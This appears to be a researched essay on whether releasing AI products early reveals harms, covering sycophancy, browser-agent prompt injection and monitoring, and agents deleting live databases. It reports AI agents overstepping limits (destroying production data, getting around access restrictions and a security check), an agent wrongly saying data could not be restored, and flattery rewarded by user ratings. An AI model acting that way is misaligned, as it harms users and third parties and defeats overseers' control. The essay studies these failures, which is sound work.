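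Meta knew how its own settings worked but seems to have misjudged how people would feel about them. In *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*, Lacsina describes privacy advocates arguing that the existence of controls mattered less than whether most people understood them. *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), by the law firm CMS, makes the related point that the underlying technology wasn't particularly novel. Even if a test had shown that the model drew faces perfectly and never produced a nude, the feature would still have been unready.

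### What only a release could have revealed

| Launch | Kind of fault | A way to find it before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Galactica | Known and accepted | Ask for references and look them up |
| Bard's advertisement | Product design and presentation | Check the advertisement |
| Gemini's images of people | Unforeseen | Ask for historical scenes |
| AI Overviews' strangest answers | Partly unforeseen | Test with jokes and satire, though some odd searches would still be missed |
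| Grok's image editing | Known risk, apparently accepted | Ask it to undress someone in a test photograph |
| Muse Image's tagging feature | Product design | Ask people with public accounts whether they would agree |

Only the AI Overviews case gives much support to the claim that developers learn things from release that they cannot learn from testing. Even there, Google could have discovered the general weakness before launch, and the public mainly supplied the strange searches that triggered it. However, these six scandals are a biased sample, because an obvious fault is more likely to make the news than a subtle one that a developer learned about from users and quietly fixed. Companies have therefore probably learned more from early release than this table suggests.

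When a developer already knows about a fault, it mostly learns from release how much of that fault the public will tolerate. Unlike Galactica's users, the women and children in Grok's pictures had not chosen to try an experimental product.

Staged release works badly when the harm falls on people who don't use the product. If Meta had offered its tagging feature to 1% of users, those users could still have tagged every eligible public account. They might well have given the feature good ratings, while the people in the pictures didn't know about it and so couldn't complain. A better first stage would have limited the feature to pictures of people who had agreed to take part.

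### The developers' defence

Developers can fairly reply that correcting widely used products quickly has made them better. Wrong answers from AI Overviews fell by two-fifths between Oumi's two rounds of testing, and the assistants in the BBC's tests improved within months. Google told NPR that it had already updated some of the answers in the experiment, and DuckDuckGo said it fixes answers continuously when users flag them. If companies had waited for a perfect chatbot, people would have had only ordinary search results, which did worse than chatbots in NPR's test.

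It is less clear how much of the improvement came from releasing the products. Oumi's second round followed a switch from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, so the gain may have come mainly from a better model, which Google could have tested privately first. Some corrections are also very narrow. After NPR sent Microsoft the searches that had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them, which does not prevent errors about new false stories. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that chatbots gave misinformation about false claims both before and after it had published fact-checks of them.

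Fixing a fault after launch also helps some people more than others. If Google fixes a bad summary, the next person who searches gets a better answer. People in fabricated images still have to live with any copies that others have saved, even if xAI later blocks that kind of image.

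## Flattery and manipulation: does user feedback reveal harm?

People who receive a wrong answer or find themselves in a fake picture can complain once they notice. User feedback is less reliable when a chatbot harms people in a way they enjoy. If a chatbot tells a man he was right to stop speaking to his brother, he may give the reply a thumbs-up, and his brother will never see the reply. Iterative deployment relies on learning from use, so it works badly when users approve of harmful replies.

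### Two early chatbots

In March 2016, Microsoft opened a chatbot called Tay to everyone on Twitter. Microsoft had built it to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, after a similar chatbot in China attracted some 40 million users. *Learning from Tay's introduction* (Microsoft, 2016) says the company had added filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay, "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Within 24 hours, a group of users launched a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness in Tay, and it began posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft took it offline and apologised.

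The user studies of Tay had revealed little about what hostile users would do. But the harm was easy to see, because Tay posted in public and the people it insulted had no reason to like it.

In February 2023, Microsoft gave its Bing chatbot to a limited group of testers in more than 169 countries. After a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of testers' ratings of the chatbot's answers were positive. It also said that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could adopt a tone that Microsoft had not intended. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) described a two-hour chat in which he deliberately steered Bing towards personal subjects. Bing repeatedly declared its love for him, insisted that he was unhappily married and urged him to leave his wife.

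Microsoft then limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day. It noted in a second *The new Bing & Edge* post that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. An average approval rate can easily hide such a small group. If each conversation counted once, the rate would fall by at most about one percentage point even if every user in those long chats disapproved.

An employee could have talked to the chatbot for two hours, as Roose did, so it is hard to accept the claim Microsoft's chief technology officer made to him that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft may even have been warned. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a November 2022 post on Microsoft's support forum in which a user in India reported abusive replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney. *Fortune* could not confirm that the replies were authentic,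 but Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing an earlier Sydney in India since late 2020. If the post was genuine, a user had already reported the fault during a small trial and nobody acted on it.

### The GPT-4o update

By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On April 24, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The company expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it. The new version was noticeably sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

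The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score used in training to make some replies more likely and others less likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

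The model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. It did well on offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts instead of live users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test to compare it with the old version, and the small number of users who tried the new one seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy.

Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off". They worried more about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few testers' impressions. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

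OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Advocates of early release have a fair point that public use exposed, within days, a problem OpenAI's checks had missed. OpenAI listed user feedback among the signals it monitored that weekend, but user ratings in the earlier A/B test had favored the update. The flattery was also sudden and obvious, and people might never have noticed it if the model had become slightly more flattering with each of ten updates.

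OpenAI afterwards changed how it decides on releases. It promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with personality, deception, reliability or hallucination, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. This gives a worried tester more influence, though OpenAI did not say how strong an impression has to be or who can insist on a delay. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an opt-in "alpha" stage for some updates, and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

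OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. The company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities. Offering this choice is a doubtful remedy, because many people may pick the personality that flatters them.

### How training for approval produces flattery

A model can learn to flatter even if nobody at the company wants it to:

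1. The model writes several replies to a request, such as a request for an opinion on a business plan.
2. A reward signal scores each reply. If the score depends on users' ratings, it mostly reflects how people felt when they read the reply, before they could find out whether the advice was good.
3. Training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Praise and agreement improve ratings on many subjects, so the model learns them as a general habit.
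4. The developer tries the new model on users, who like being praised, and the model passes.

The A/B test gave so little protection because it measured user approval, which OpenAI had also used as part of the model's training. If the model had learned to flatter users for approval, the flattery could also improve its test results.

A small change in the weight given to approval can be enough to make flattery win. Suppose that a reply's total score is

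(1 − w)Q + wA,

where *Q* is its quality according to the other signals, *A* is user approval and *w* is the weight on approval. An honest review of the business plan has *Q* = 0.9 and *A* = 0.6, and a flattering one has *Q* = 0.5 and *A* = 0.8. The honest review scores higher only if 0.4(1 − *w*) > 0.2*w*, or *w* < 2/3. At a weight of 0.6 training favours honesty, and at 0.7 it favours flattery.

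Training can also turn a slight preference among users into a strong tendency in the model. In a standard simplified model of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between their scores and a smaller β lets the model move further from its earlier behaviour. If people prefer the flattering reply 55% of the time, the usual conversion gives Δ = log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by about 7.4, which would raise its frequency from 20% of replies to about 65%. These numbers are only examples, since OpenAI has not published its settings.

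Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot show the same conflict between approval and welfare. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations on Claude.ai that had the potential to disempower users in ways they would regret. Such conversations were relatively rare, but those with moderate or severe potential had higher thumbs-up rates than the average conversation. An automated judge trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply, so replacing users' ratings with an AI's may not remove the problem. The study measured only the potential for harm, and some of these users may have wanted to leave a decision to someone else.

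### Measuring sycophancy

A developer can measure sycophancy without asking users what they like. It can ask a model the same question while posing as people with opposite opinions, and see whether the answer changes to suit each one. It can challenge the model's correct answers and count how often the model changes them. It can also describe a quarrel from each side and check whether the model tells both people they were right.

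Researchers can also compare models with people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

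A model's instructions make a large difference to its accuracy when users push back. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) repeatedly challenged GPT-5.4-mini's answers. Its accuracy under this pressure was 59.6% with no special instructions, 81.9% when they told it to put accuracy before agreement, and 8.7% when they told it to agree with the user as much as possible.

Several tests of this kind were public before OpenAI's April 2025 update, so the company could have checked for sycophancy before the launch without exposing anyone to it.

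### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticised their actions. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss political questions with models given different instructions, and had 198 others get feedback on emails they had written.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest used none. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made choices about matters such as investments and charitable giving, with an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or no chatbot.

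| Experiment | How people judged the AI | Effect on the people |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, real conflicts | Rated the sycophantic AI's replies 9% higher and were 13% more willing to return | Felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Found the sycophantic AI more understanding and helpful | Satisfaction with real social contact was 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 with the neutral AI |
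| Naveed and Fain | Found the accuracy-first AI less respectful and satisfying | No significant difference in how often opinions changed or in final writing quality |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Found the more sycophantic AI less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one | Ordinary AI drew people with opposite leanings closer together, and extra sycophancy weakened this effect |

The findings on conflict are worrying because they involve a third person who has no say in the ratings. Cheng and colleagues analysed the messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, and found that 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. People's judgments did not depend on whether they thought the advice came from a human or an AI, so labelling it as AI-generated is unlikely to protect them.

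But nobody knew who was right in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had good reason to feel surer of themselves. The hypothetical conflicts are better evidence that flattery distorts judgment, because other people had already judged the user to be wrong. Flattery made participants in those conflicts feel 43% to 62% more in the right. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval rather than with a neutral AI, which probably makes the effect look larger.

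The three-week study is the clearest example of a downside that user ratings didn't reveal. Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot kept reporting good conversations with it, but they became slightly less satisfied with people than participants who used the neutral one. They didn't spend less time with others. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more. Still, when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

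Conlon and Schwardmann's results are the best reason not to assume that a flattering chatbot is worse than none. Their ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic but still gave people useful information. It brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together and improved accuracy on questions with a right answer. They also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that AI advice would push people further apart. They tested 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy.

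These results are compatible. Someone choosing an investment can benefit from facts even if they come with praise, whereas someone deciding whether to apologise mostly needs an honest judgment. Users also seem to want only so much flattery, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already provide about that much.

Even so, ratings are a poor way to detect excessive flattery. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between people's ratings of the ordinary model and of the one that kept only 8.7% accuracy under pressure. A developer who saw only those ratings would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

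### Lawsuits over deaths and delusions

More serious claims have reached the courts. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had cut months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o to one week so it could launch before a Google event. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, arguing that Raine had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

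Raine died two weeks before the April 2025 update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. The lawsuit concerns GPT-4o as OpenAI first released it in May 2024.

Plaintiffs were still filing new cases in late 2026. In June, a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* described the case as part of "mounting litigation". Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, reported that a man with bipolar disorder claimed the chatbot had encouraged his manic thinking. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to kill him.

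These are all allegations from complaints, which give only one side's account. Counting cases can't settle whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. Worldwide, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 45,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect.

By the same arithmetic, a real effect could easily escape notice. If the chatbot raised the risk by 1%, it would cause about 450 extra deaths a year. A year-long experiment would need nearly two billion people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that increase. Investigators therefore have to examine individual cases closely, and lawsuits can help by forcing a company to hand over conversations and internal documents.

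### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its Preparedness Framework tracks on April 15, 2025, ten days before the sycophantic update reached all users. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Persuasion fits badly with the framework's requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible, because it usually works slowly and people can change their minds.

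OpenAI's old persuasion category would probably not have stopped the update, though the timing looks bad. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion in 2024, and its rules allowed release at that level. Persuasion tests also tend to measure whether a model can change someone's mind, while flattery strengthens what the person already believes.

A better criticism is that the replacement measures mainly target misuse of the model. A chatbot can flatter a lonely user without anyone running an influence operation or breaking the terms of service. OpenAI partly filled this gap in May by making model behaviour a possible reason to block a launch. Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation has the same gap because it also concerns misuse.

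### What developers need besides ratings

When users like what harms them and nobody else is checking for the harm, a developer learns no more about it from a trial of a billion conversations than from a trial of a thousand. The developer needs evidence beyond user feedback.

| Harm | Why ratings miss it | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Too much agreement | Users often enjoy it | Sycophancy tests and expert testers before launch |
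| Less satisfaction with other people | Each chat feels good, and the change takes weeks | Randomised studies lasting weeks or months |
| Damage to a partner, relative or colleague | That person doesn't rate the chat | Studies that also follow the other person |
| Delusions and self-harm | Cases are rare, and the user may trust the chatbot or be unable to report | Reports from families and doctors, and expert review of the conversations |

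A large company can afford long studies. A study needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues found that social satisfaction dropped by 0.2 standard deviations, which would take about 400 people per group to detect.

Time is a bigger difficulty. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. A three-week study fits between updates, but a year-long study would end several versions too late. A developer could instead keep a small, randomly chosen group of consenting users on a less flattering version through several updates, and regularly ask both them and users of the standard version about their lives as well as about the chatbot.

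Expert judgment is faster but can raise false alarms, and a company can't cancel every launch that feels slightly wrong to someone. It could ask testers to write down their concerns before they see the A/B results, then check after each launch which concerns proved right. Over time it would learn which testers' concerns should delay a release. Families and doctors may notice a delusion that the user can't recognise, but they can't rate the model's responses, so they need a way to report it to someone with the authority to withdraw the model.

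## Unreliable agent products: do small trials limit the damage?

An agent can mistakenly delete a file, spend money or email a stranger before anyone checks what it is doing, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only after a person acts on it. The developer can still roll back the model, as OpenAI did with a flattering version of GPT-4o, but that doesn't restore the file or recall the email.

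OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early test of Operator, an agent that used its own browser to do things like order groceries and manage email. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran it on 100 typical tasks, and it made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

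OpenAI then trained Operator to ask for confirmation before acts such as buying something or sending an email, and estimated that this cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If the cut applied equally to the five worst errors, about one task in 200 would still go badly wrong. Someone who ran five tasks a day would have such an error roughly every 40 days. (The sample was small. The true rate before safeguards could have been anywhere from about 2% to 11%.)

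Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. This is especially dangerous in a browser, where the user may already be logged in to email, shopping and work accounts.

### Anthropic's browser agent

On August 26, 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 Max plan subscribers a browser agent, Claude for Chrome (later Claude in Chrome). In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic said it still had vulnerabilities to fix before a general release. It gave the usual reason for iterative deployment, that internal tests can't reproduce real use, and asked for testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

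Anthropic had already tried 123 prompt injections on the agent. They succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, the safeguards cut their success rate from 35.7% to zero. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate", but that figure is for an autonomous mode. By default, the agent asked the user before taking risky steps such as purchases. Anthropic also blocked it from financial, adult and pirated-content sites.

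The later stages come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) and, for the last row, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

| Date | Who had access | What the agent could newly do |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Read, click and navigate |
| September 16 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Keep working while the user looks at another tab |
| September 29 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | Work in several tabs at once |
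| November 24 | All Max subscribers | Run on a schedule, and carry out an approved plan without asking again |
| December 18 | All paid plans | Take tasks from Anthropic's coding and desktop programs |
| August 2026 | General availability on paid plans | Act without the user's approval if a classifier judges the action safe |

Anthropic gave the agent more freedom while also releasing it to more people. This makes the trial harder to learn from, because a test in which 1,000 people approved each risky step can't show how the agent behaves when it runs on a schedule with nobody watching. The agent could not open financial sites in the pilot, but now it can ask permission to open them, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. The same guide advises people not to use the agent to manage financial accounts, and makes the user responsible for everything it does.

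The measured risk fell a lot before the larger stages of the release. In November, Anthropic reported tests with an automated attacker that combined many known techniques. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 7.6% of the time with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. The company wrote that even 1% was a "meaningful risk", and opened the agent to all Max subscribers.

A harder test later made the November figure look much too optimistic. By August 2026, Anthropic's newest models resisted every attack in its original test, so the company built a new one from stronger attacks by professional testers. On the new test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards of November 2025, barely less than the 17.6% with none. The two tests used different settings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a skilled attacker in December 2025, when every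 paying customer could already use the agent, would probably have succeeded far more often than Anthropic's published rate suggested.

Anthropic's newest safeguards do well even on the harder test. No attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

It is unclear how much of this progress came from the trial, because Anthropic trains its models on attacks found by its own automated attackers, hired testers and monitoring of real use, and doesn't say how many came from each. A small pilot may also attract few attackers, since they would gain little by planting instructions around the web for an agent that only 1,000 people have.

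### OpenAI's browser agents

OpenAI also began with a limited release. In January 2025, it offered Operator only to American subscribers to its Pro plan, and in *Introducing Operator* (2025) it promised wider access once it was confident that the product was safe. Operator refused tasks such as bank transfers, and on email sites it paused if the user stopped watching. On 31 prompt injections that had fooled earlier versions, it was susceptible 23% of the time, compared with 62% without safeguards. OpenAI added a monitor that caught all but one of 77 attacks. During one round of testing, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day, so it could respond quickly once it knew about an attack.

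In July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which could also run code and read connected accounts. It began releasing the agent to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that, despite the added safeguards, the agent's "overall risk profile is higher" because it has more tools and more users.

With its Atlas browser that October, OpenAI relied more on limiting what the agent could do than on limiting who could use it. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) announced a preview of agent mode for all Plus, Pro and Business users on the first day. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions, and users could keep it logged out of their accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that people were posting working prompt injections on social media within two days. Willison complained that the main defence seemed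 to be "expecting the user to carefully watch" the agent at all times.

Two months after the launch, OpenAI found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI found the attacks with a model it had trained to search for them in simulation. That weakens the case for learning from customers, because OpenAI could in principle have run the same search before launch. The company doesn't expect ever to solve prompt injection completely. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (August 2026) reported that attacks on GPT-5.6 still succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through direct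 chat.

OpenAI closed Atlas that month and moved its functions into ChatGPT. It credited lessons from users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser", according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists mostly convenience improvements, such as multiple tabs and better navigation.

### Three deleted databases

The best-documented accidents involved coding agents on general sale rather than in limited trials. In each, the agent made a bad decision, but the amount of damage depended on its permissions and the state of the backups.

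#### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that builds apps for people who may not be able to program. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, had been trying the agent for days when it deleted his database during a code freeze, a period in which it was supposed to change nothing. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself, according to Fortune (2025).

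Replit's agent disobeyed an instruction and then gave wrong advice about recovering the data. But it could reach live data only because Replit used one database for previews, testing and the finished app, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains. A backup existed, so the lasting harm was small. Lemkin's app was a demonstration, though he said he had lost about 100 hours of work.

Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund. The company separated development databases from live ones, improved its restore function and began building a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database. But if the agent deletes a table in the development database, the table is also deleted from the live one when the user publishes the app.

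#### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs online courses in data engineering. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes asking Anthropic's Claude Code to set up a new website using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems according to a file listing what exists. Against Claude's advice, he put the new site in the same setup as his course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

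He had recently changed computers and left the file behind, so Terraform began building everything a second time. He stopped it and asked Claude to remove the duplicates while he copied the old file, which listed the live platform, to the new computer. Claude loaded that file, said it would be "cleaner and simpler" to have Terraform destroy the resources, and did so, deleting two and a half years of student work.

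Claude should have checked what the file now covered before running the command. Grigorev had also given Claude permission to destroy live systems, and he blames himself for that. The automatic backups disappeared with the database. Amazon, his cloud provider, found a copy he couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours.

#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Cursor found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live data in nine seconds.

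The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Its instructions prohibited destructive actions that nobody had requested, and Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". The larger problem was the token, which Crane had created to manage web addresses but which could delete anything in his account with the hosting company, Railway. Crane says Railway offered no narrower tokens. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab (*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) replies that it did offer them, but admits that its design steered people towards the broadest ones.

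The backups that Crane could see were deleted with the volume, and his newest separate copy was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data from its own disaster backups. Its website had long allowed users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but its programming interface, which agents tend to use, had not. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that both would allow 48 hours.

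### Matching permissions to reliability

The average loss per task is roughly

p × (1 − c) × L,

where *p* is the chance of a serious error, *c* is the chance that someone or something stops it in time, and *L* is the damage if nobody does. Better models reduce *p*, and confirmation raises *c*. Permissions and backups limit *L*, and they do so even when the developer has badly underestimated *p*. For example, if one purchase in 200 goes wrong and nobody catches it, an agent with a $50 spending limit loses at most 25 cents per purchase on average. With access to a $20,000 account, it could lose $100.

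The three accidents give a rough check on which measures would have helped.

| Measure | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation that the agent can't skip | Probably | No, as Grigorev saw the command and let it run | Probably |
| Read-only access to live systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate test environment | Yes | Probably | No, as the token worked in both |
| Working undo | It existed, but the agent denied it | Would have saved a day | Would have saved days |

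Read-only access limits damage best, but an agent that can't change anything live leaves more work to people. Grigorev accepted the extra work: his agents no longer run Terraform commands, and he reviews each plan and runs it himself. The restriction also has to be outside the model's control. Crane cites a Cursor employee who admitted in December 2025 to a "critical bug" in a mode that was supposed to keep the agent from changing anything.

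Warnings are an even weaker safeguard. Prisma, which makes database software, points out that when a warning stops an automated command, the error message often includes the option that skips the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task will use it. Prisma links this behaviour to a case where an agent deleted 87 tables because a settings file pointed to the live database.

Undo is the least disruptive way to protect stored data, since it lets the agent work at full speed. It can't reverse a sent email or a leaked password, so the agent needs to get confirmation before sending emails or sharing passwords, or be barred from doing so.

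### Whether people read what they approve

Confirmation works only if the user notices that something is wrong. Critics object that people who see many requests soon approve them without reading. Reading may not be enough either. Grigorev, an experienced engineer who taught Terraform, read the agent's explanation, but it sounded reasonable and he didn't check it.

Users are also likely to approve carelessly if nearly all the warnings they see are false. Operator's monitor wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 336 in every 100,000. If one screen in 100,000 contained a real attack, users would see about 336 false alarms for each true one. Someone who always clicked "continue" would be right more than 99% of the time and would have little reason to become more careful before a real attack.

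These are reasons to expect a problem, but they don't show how large it is. A high approval rate wouldn't show that either, because most requests deserve approval. A developer could measure it by occasionally showing consenting users a fake request with an obvious fault, such as an order for the wrong item, and counting how many approve it.

Anthropic has responded by having its browser agent ask for approval less often. *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says that a classifier now checks each action against the user's request, and that the agent still asks before making a purchase or sharing personal data. Users should find it easier to take these remaining questions seriously. But Anthropic's published success rates for the classifier cover only prompt injection, and all three database deletions were accidents. A classifier might well have let Claude destroy Grigorev's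 platform, since he had asked it to delete things.

### Did the trials reduce harm or move it to early users?

Anthropic's trial probably did both. Suppose every user faced one attack of the kind Anthropic tested in 2025. At 11.2%, attacks would have succeeded against about 112 of the first 1,000 users. If Anthropic had instead opened the agent to 100,000 people that August, the number would have been about 11,200. Waiting until the rate was 1.4% would have reduced this to about 1,400. The early users each faced eight times the later risk, but there were few of them, and they had volunteered after reading about the danger. The reduction would have been much smaller if attackers had quickly learned the stronger techniques in Anthropic's later test.

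Limiting the number of users does much less to protect the people around them, as with Meta's photo-tagging feature. PocketOS was one customer with one agent, and that agent left rental firms across the United States without their bookings. A trial of 1,000 such customers could harm many people who had never heard of it. Anthropic partly dealt with this by blocking financial sites and turning away testers with sensitive setups. For agents, the size of a stage depends at least as much on what each one can reach as on how many people have it. An agent that can draft emails but not send them may be safer with 100,000 users than an agent with access to live databases is with 1,000.

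## Is a model safer while only its developer uses it?

Keeping an unready model inside the company isn't always the cautious choice if what an agent can access matters at least as much as how many people can use it. Few people can use the model there, but it may be able to read the company's source code, run programs on its computing clusters and post in the staff chat. If it also has internet access, it can damage systems outside the company.

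### The case for keeping it inside

During internal deployment, the developer knows every user, and few of them will want help with a crime. The developer can record everything the model does without storing customers' private conversations. Staff can judge the model's work in their own field and complain directly to the people who trained it. If something goes wrong, the company can more easily decide to switch the model off, because doing so won't break anyone's product.

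In 2026 OpenAI found and reduced serious faults in one model in just this way, before any customer could use it.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. The model could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited use of it inside the company and monitored what it did.

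Earlier models had usually gone back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one, which had no users outside OpenAI, often kept trying. In one test, it had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only on OpenAI's internal Slack. Instead, it followed the public benchmark's instructions to post on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and spent an hour getting around the restrictions on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

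In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security check blocked it, but it got past the check while telling the user what it was doing. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a monitor that judged one action at a time might have missed the plan.

OpenAI's tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions, and made those sessions easier for users to inspect. A new monitor reviewed the whole sequence of actions and could pause a session until the user had looked at it.

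OpenAI then replayed a small set of past cases with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating seems too low in at least one case, where the model tried to kill every process it was allowed to kill on a machine and failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI didn't publish the number of cases or the share the safeguards caught. A model also doesn't always misbehave again when a case is replayed, so a good result may be partly luck.

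OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It published this account on July 20. The day before, a security alert had led it to discover a much worse failure in its cybersecurity tests, where it had deliberately left these safeguards off.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Developers run cybersecurity tests to find out how dangerous a model could be, so they test it without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

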